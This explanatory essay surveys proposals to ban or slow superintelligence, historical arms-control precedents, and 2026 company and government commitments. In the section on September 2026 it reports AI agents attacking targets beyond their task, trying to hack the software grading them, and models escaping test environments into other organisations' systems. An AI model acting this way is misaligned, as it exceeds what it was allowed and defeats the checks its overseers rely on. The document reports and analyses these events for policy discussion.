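Under the draft treaty, members would first respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could sabotage the offender's computers or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips and would still face attack if it pursued superintelligence. These rules might work against a small country, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce them against the United States or China without risking nuclear war.

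In Plan A, each of the two countries could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes this stalemate in detail but provides no real procedures for making decisions.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a collapse of the agreement could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed it. By then, countries could have many more chips and know about powerful methods they had agreed not to use, so a new race might be extremely fast. A faster race adds little risk if superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction without a deal, but it could add a lot if that risk would have been 10%. The threat to destroy computing power is meant to prevent such a race, but it works only if both governments still believe it when relations are at their worst.

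Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries deter each other with threats, without first agreeing to a ban. If one country seemed close to AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". To reduce the risk of war, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The idea has some precedent, since the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian nuclear equipment.

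Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A government can usually tell when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but it would have to guess how close a rival was to superintelligence. Much of the progress happens in software, and a secret training run might take only a few months. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, so the rival might not believe the threat. Sabotage may also only delay a developer that has copies of the model elsewhere.

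Under deterrence, a country that chose narrow AI could still be attacked by mistake, because from outside, a large data centre that designs drugs can look much like one that trains a general model. The country would want inspectors to confirm what it was doing. Deterrence therefore needs some of the same verification as a treaty, even though it does not require a ban.

### When would the ban end?

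Aguirre's caps would last until countries agreed to lift them, for example because developers could prove that a system was safe. The agency in charge could also tighten them.

The draft treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it could last for decades. They suggest ending it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and agree on which methods work. Governments might also want plans for unemployment and for preventing a few people from gaining too much power. Members would review the treaty every three years.

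Supporters of Plan A think a long delay is itself dangerous, because arms agreements can collapse, hidden projects can advance, and cheaper chips can make cheating easier. So they would use AI as capable as the best human experts to work on safety during the pause, and guard it closely in case it isn't trustworthy. They think people could hand some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to well-tested AI around 2040, and build superintelligence after that. *Introducing Plan A* adds that if those systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

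Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI to solve its own safety problems, because the systems might not be able to or might not be trying to. This disagreement affects medicine too, because Plan A would give researchers human-level general AI years before the draft treaty might.

### Making narrow AI worth choosing

Allowing narrow AI wouldn't by itself persuade many investors to move from chatbots to medicine. Governments could change this by paying for what companies have little reason to provide, without waiting for a treaty. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes a science programme run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and also suggests publicly owned or nonprofit AI developers.

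Shared data might help more than cheaper computing would. The 150,000 protein structures behind AlphaFold cost around $15 billion to work out, at an often-quoted average of about $100,000 each. That is slightly less than Alphabet now invests in a month. Governments and charities paid for much of that work long before anyone could build AlphaFold. A similar collection of data on how tumours respond to treatment could help with the shortage that Javorsky describes. To protect patients' privacy, hospitals could keep their own records and let researchers send models to them for training.

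Prizes would pay only for success. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a market they could count on. Governments could make a similar promise for a new antibiotic or a drug for a neglected disease. But a company might use a general model to win the prize. To favour narrow AI, the sponsor would have to restrict which systems entrants could use, and might get a worse drug.

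Halving the time for the approval application and review would shorten rentosertib's timeline by only about 3%. Paying for more trial sites, or accepting blood markers as early evidence, could save more time. These changes would help drugs from general AI just as much, but they would reduce what patients lose while superintelligence is forbidden.

Countries could also share medical tools and data with everyone who joined the agreement, which would give poorer countries a reason to sign. Cutting off a country that cheated would be harder to justify, because its patients would suffer.

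## Have countries given up powerful technologies before?

Countries have given up biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and several other technologies, although some governments cheated. In each case people kept a substitute or a peaceful use, as they would if governments banned superintelligence but allowed narrow AI. Keeping these alternatives sometimes made restraint easier, but it sometimes helped cheats hide banned work. The closest comparisons are the ozone treaty and the rules that let countries have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Private companies stood to make less money from any of these technologies than they do from AI.

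### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely.

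DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed limits for years but supported an international agreement in 1986. It could hope to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Customers lost little too, because refrigerators still worked with other coolants. Governments exempted asthma inhalers until manufacturers had developed alternatives, much as the draft AI treaty would allow exemptions for medical technology.

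Poorer countries got extra time and money, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

Governments report how much they produce and trade of ozone-depleting gases, and scientists can check these reports by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace for foreign scientists to find.

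The United States also had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would still be worth more than 60 times the cost. An American ban on superintelligence would protect Americans much less if China built it anyway.

The ozone treaty suggests that companies accept a ban more readily when they can sell the substitute. Narrow medical AI could replace some of what general models do in drug discovery, but it can't write software for a bank. OpenAI would therefore lose far more by switching to it than DuPont lost by giving up CFCs. A ban on superintelligence alone would be easier to accept, because companies could keep selling the general models they already have.

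### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could use nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Narrow AI would have roughly the same role in a ban on superintelligence as nuclear energy has in this treaty.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of the material. Each country declares what it has. Inspectors then weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if anyone diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

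In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped, but the United States also protected its allies and pressed some of them, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon weapons research. The treaty did not stop Iraq from running a secret programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The agency gained wider powers afterwards. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

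Countries have accepted intrusive inspections to keep a peaceful technology, but that technology can bring them close to the forbidden one. A country that has enriched uranium for a power station has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. A program that reads mammograms is nowhere near superintelligence, but the owner of a large data centre for drug discovery could similarly use its chips to train a general model.

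In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An AI treaty that would keep the United States ahead of China could fail for the same reason. However, the 1968 treaty is also unequal, and nearly every country joined it, partly because each wanted to keep its neighbours from getting the bomb.

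Limits on nuclear testing show that banning one method may not slow an arms race if a good substitute is still allowed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, mainly because people feared radioactive fallout. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they still allowed those. The three countries kept the agreement, which they could check with their own instruments, and fallout declined. But both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, nearly all of them underground, and their arms race continued. An AI agreement that capped training runs but left research unrestricted could fail in much the same way.

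A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, with a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. It has never come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country confirmed to have exploded a nuclear device. Governments can therefore keep to a limit for many years without a binding treaty, especially if they have other ways to maintain their weapons, such as the computer simulations and smaller experiments the United States uses.

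### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, although the United States had a working programme. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah. American officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

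The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons but let them continue peaceful and defensive research, such as work on vaccines. It did not require routine inspections, because American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept them. According to Cross (2021), the US negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

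The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. When the United States and Britain complained about the programme in 1990, Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its leaders, gave a deputy foreign minister a written denial. According to CISSM (2019), the deputy minister replied that he knew "that none of what is written here is true". Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

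*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests why Soviet leaders chose to cheat. Soviet biologists had fallen behind in genetic engineering and used its military potential to win support for their field. The general in charge of biological weapons probably also told colleagues that the United States had secretly moved its own programme into companies and universities. This was false, but the United States had no agreed way to disprove it. Much of this account is a reconstruction, because Russia still keeps the records secret. If it is right, the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and also made it easier for Soviet officials to believe that the United States was cheating too.

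NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments are still discussing verification for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) ahead of a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in December 2026 that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

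### Why arms control fails for some technologies

Nuclear and biological technology both have peaceful uses, but countries accepted regular inspections only for nuclear technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute such differences to two features of a technology.

Two features of a technology affect whether countries can verify an agreement to limit it. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military and civilian uses apart. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as weaknesses in other weapons or a company's manufacturing methods. When a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, countries need close inspections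 but can't safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

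Nuclear technology fits the theory well. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but an inspector at a reactor could learn little about tanks or aircraft. Inspections could also give Moscow less reason to attack by reassuring it that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. By contrast, biotechnology is used throughout medicine, farming and industry, so an inspector would have many more places to check and could learn many more commercial secrets.

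Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 military technologies. They counted some more than once because the technology had changed, which made 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. They scored the cases themselves, knowing how each had turned out, and politics could explain some of the results.

Technologies that changed category are more persuasive evidence. In 1964, talks on a missile freeze failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits without on-site inspections. In space, military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart as satellites gained more uses. A craft that could dock with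 a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because a military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and letting inspectors read that code could reveal how a government's other systems work. They suggest that countries restrict uses of AI that others can observe, instead of restricting what countries may own. For example, governments could forbid machines to launch nuclear weapons. But nobody could respond until after a violation, which would be too late if the violation were building a superintelligence that no one could control.

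But a ban on superintelligence would apply to both military and civilian AI, so inspectors would have to separate forbidden training runs, such as very large ones, from permitted ones, rather than military AI from civilian. Training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of chips in a limited number of data centres, which makes it more like enriching uranium than biotechnology. Running finished models is much closer to the dead zone, since businesses and armies already use them for all kinds of work.

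Different kinds of narrow AI belong in different places in the table. A small program that reads mammograms is easy to distinguish from a frontier training run, so an agreement could exempt it. A protein model that could help design either a vaccine or a pathogen has the same problem as the rest of biotechnology. Governments could learn from the missile case and make permitted medical AI easier to recognise, for example by running it in registered data centres with slower connections.

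### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many governments banned the cloning of human babies. They feared for the children's health and objected to treating people as manufactured copies. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned person.

Human reproductive cloning is a weak test of restraint because few people wanted it. Couples who couldn't conceive could already turn to fertility treatment, and no country could gain a military advantage from clones. Some countries, including Britain, also let scientists clone embryos for research, as long as nobody implanted them.

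Editing the genes of an embryo is more tempting, because it could prevent inherited disease, but the changes can pass to future generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but nobody had stopped him, even though some scientists abroad knew of his plans. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made the practice a specific crime. The public condemnation and his prison sentence probably discouraged others.

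Doctors can still edit a patient's own cells without changing the genes that the patient's children inherit. In 2023 British regulators approved such a treatment for sickle-cell disease. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can often have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. These substitutes provide much of the medical benefit of heritable editing and make the ban on it easier to accept, which is encouraging for supporters of narrow medical AI. But one person who breaks the gene-editing ban harms a few children, whereas one developer who breaks a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

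### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

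The pause seems to have held, although nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, scientists depended on public grants, and breaking the pause could ruin a scientist's reputation. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding. A year later, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used genetic material that the agency hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. The agency relaxed its rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safe, and human insulin from altered bacteria reached patients in 1982.

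Biologists also bred weakened bacteria as a safer substitute. These could grow in a laboratory but were very unlikely to survive outside it. Tool AI is a similar idea, but users can often restore its missing ability far more easily than a bacterium can regain missing genes.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites Grace's finding that both the Asilomar scientists and people worried about AI had to reason about new and complicated risks. But the Asilomar scientists postponed a few kinds of experiment for several months, before most of the companies in their field existed. By contrast, the AI companies that an open letter asked to pause in 2023 already had products to sell and investors to satisfy.

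### How common is restraint?

The ozone treaty, which some campaigners cite as their example, is the greatest success. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks at a much wider set of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and risk, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet.

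Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget those they didn't. But a list of abandoned projects is biased in the other direction, because it includes many that were too expensive or wouldn't have worked. Those cases are weak evidence that a country would give up something valuable. Maas suggests, for instance, that early electric cars declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. He accepts that motives are hard to establish and that many of the roughly 160 cases in his survey need more analysis. Without a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop, nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds.

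Researchers can reduce this problem by studying only technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) takes this approach with geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These are better comparisons for AI than an aircraft design that had no chance of success, although none involved a race between great powers.

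A ban on superintelligence would also have to come before the technology exists. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studies agreements of this kind since 1850, including limits on weather weapons. He finds that they appeal only to unusually far-sighted countries that expect to lose an early lead quickly. The United States could fit, because its lead over China is short. But many American officials hope to extend that lead with chip controls, which gives them less reason to negotiate it away.

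### Why AI could be harder

The greatest difference between AI and most of these cases is how much money companies would lose by giving it up. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas general AI is nearly all that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but its technology spread anyway. However, England was trying to keep the machines for itself, so its ban was more like American chip controls than a ban shared by all countries.

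AI is also easier to copy. A thief who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, but one who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if they let anyone develop or release a catastrophically dangerous system. It also proposes restraining weaker systems that could speed up the development of dangerous ones. Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades after the first bomb, but they might not have that chance with superintelligence.

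BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI development. Nixon could end a weapons programme by ordering his own officials to stop. A president who wanted to stop OpenAI would probably need a new law and would face heavy lobbying. But AI companies advertise what their products can do, so governments know more about them than they knew about Biopreparat.

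An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. The main reply, made in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, is that governments can verify and enforce limits through the existing supply chain, because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. In this respect AI is easier to control than nuclear technology, since more than a dozen countries mine uranium, and much easier than biological weapons, which a country can develop with ordinary laboratory equipment. But this advantage will shrink as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train dangerous AI.

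## What limits have companies and governments accepted so far?

AI companies have accepted outside auditors and a few short delays, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Most of these steps are voluntary, and the companies took theirs after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Competitors have agreed on checks that burden them little, but not on limits that could change who leads. No company or government has accepted a fixed ceiling on how capable AI may become.

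### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk were among those who signed. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

No leading company agreed to the pause the letter requested. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month, and within a year Google and Anthropic had released models that rivaled GPT-4. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company may have met the request for a few months without agreeing to it.

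Companies have made promises about safety procedures. The most ambitious came in May 2024, when 16 companies, including one from China, signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. In principle this limits capability, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have reached it.

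Competition has since weakened such promises. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Both companies were behaving like players in a trust game, who hold back only if they expect others to do the same.

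Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He is probably right about the research, but governments could have used the time to train auditors and set up inspections. They had made little progress on either when the accidents of 2026 began.

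### What changed in September 2026

Amodei called for slower development that month because, he said, AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. He also cited the summer's attacks involving Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the software grading them.

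Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with similar aims could do. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, but the accidents behind it involved more than one company. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

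On September 29, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Amodei's first essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

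Other leaders' words and actions were harder to reconcile. Altman wanted to delay OpenAI's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and had just launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause, but the White House accord he has now signed does not include one.

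The White House objected mainly to regulation. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Trump had already dismissed the warnings, and at the launch of the accord the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Agreements and voluntary steps since then

| Step | Does it bind? | Who checks it? | Does it limit capability? |
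|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | No | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | No |
| Deadlines for the Accord, December 3 | No | The White House published the dates but set no penalty | No |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September | Neither side has published any means of enforcement | Nobody named in public | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No | The evaluators | No |
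| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next | No, it is an experiment | The evaluators could | It slows research but sets no ceiling |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft, which also has a team working on superintelligence, did not. The roughly one-page text describes four layers of control. Under it, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including any tendency to enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should make sure that the company fixes any problems.

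Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text allows for later laws. A public promise can also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception. But the Accord is so general that few actions would clearly break it.

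The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

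Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law sets standards for their work and investors can sue over false accounts. The Accord provides neither safeguard. Its value will depend on whether auditors report serious faults and whether companies delay products in response.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

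The United States and China announced their AI incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House described it in almost the same terms. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the idea in talks before the summit. Bessent wants each country to be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

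As of mid-November, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would trigger a warning. If an American AI agent spread to Chinese hospitals' computers, an early warning could help the hospitals and reassure Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. But the United States would have to admit it had lost control of the agent, and might reveal something about what its models can do.

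Cold War history gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. The hotline showed that the two governments could settle practical matters while they remained rivals, though it didn't cause the test ban. More recent experience is less encouraging. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

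### A waiting period for new models

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In it, he asks for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside every leading company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The law would also let the government block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could still pass stricter laws.

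The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule would cover only that use, so a drug company could use the new model immediately, as long as the model had passed the other checks. Patients would therefore lose little from this part of the law.

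Anthropic is trying, on its own, a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

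Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The evaluators inside the company could check whether it keeps its promise, an improvement on most earlier commitments. But the public may see little of what they find, since Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's October assessment.

### How much time would this buy?

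A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length if the older model is nearly as useful. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a company that waits 60 days does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. The rule has more effect when each model improves more on the last, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The losses also add up over several generations of models.

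Two groups have estimated the delays using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI might automate AI research. Lifland estimated the delay to full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
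|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

Anthropic's six-week delay to one pre-training run gains far less time, only two to three days by the same model, because the company's other research continues.

These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured such delays. Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and he considers these assumptions generous. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his, since they come from the same model. The comparison between the measures is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because holding back one model or one training run achieves little if researchers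 can carry on with something almost as good.

Gould and Bostock estimate that holding back each new model for 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If longer waits added time at the same rate, a company would have to hold back each model for about six months to gain one year.

### Too little, or too much?

Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h instead of stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85. He calculates that six 14-day waits would provide only 84 days, even if six more generations of Claude remained before the point of no return and all progress stopped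 during each wait. The computer model gives a lower figure, 37 days, because research continues during the waits.

Häggström objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have written in its favour.

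Whether one company should stop depends largely on how others respond. If its customers and researchers moved to OpenAI, the danger would fall only a little, and the industry would lose one of its more cautious developers. But stopping could help far more than a 14-day wait if it convinced Congress that the danger was real. Nobody has good evidence on which outcome is more likely, because no leading company has tried stopping.

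In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's strategy of keeping Anthropic in the lead to set a good example. He argues that it encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies encouraging the race. But he supports Amodei's call to let states go further than federal law and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

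Others think Amodei is asking for too much, or for the wrong reasons. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. There is some basis for suspicion, as Basu reports that Anthropic used its share prospectus to set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company of that size can also afford audits more easily than a small competitor can. But self-interest explains the demand for a waiting period less well, because a wait would hurt Anthropic in particular if METR is right that AI is already speeding up the company's research.

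The objection that slowing down would help China has some force. If American companies have a seven-month lead, a 60-day wait that shortens it by about four months would leave them only about three, assuming that Chinese developers didn't slow down. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models. Amodei replies that the lead is long enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also hold China back in other ways, such as chip controls. Lifland thinks the lead is too short because making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States needs a deal with China, such as Plan A.

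### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Sacks told the heads of the AI companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but he did not mention antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have less choice and might pay more for existing ones. A court could see this as a cartel limiting its output. Companies can face large fines and triple damages under the act, and executives can go to prison.

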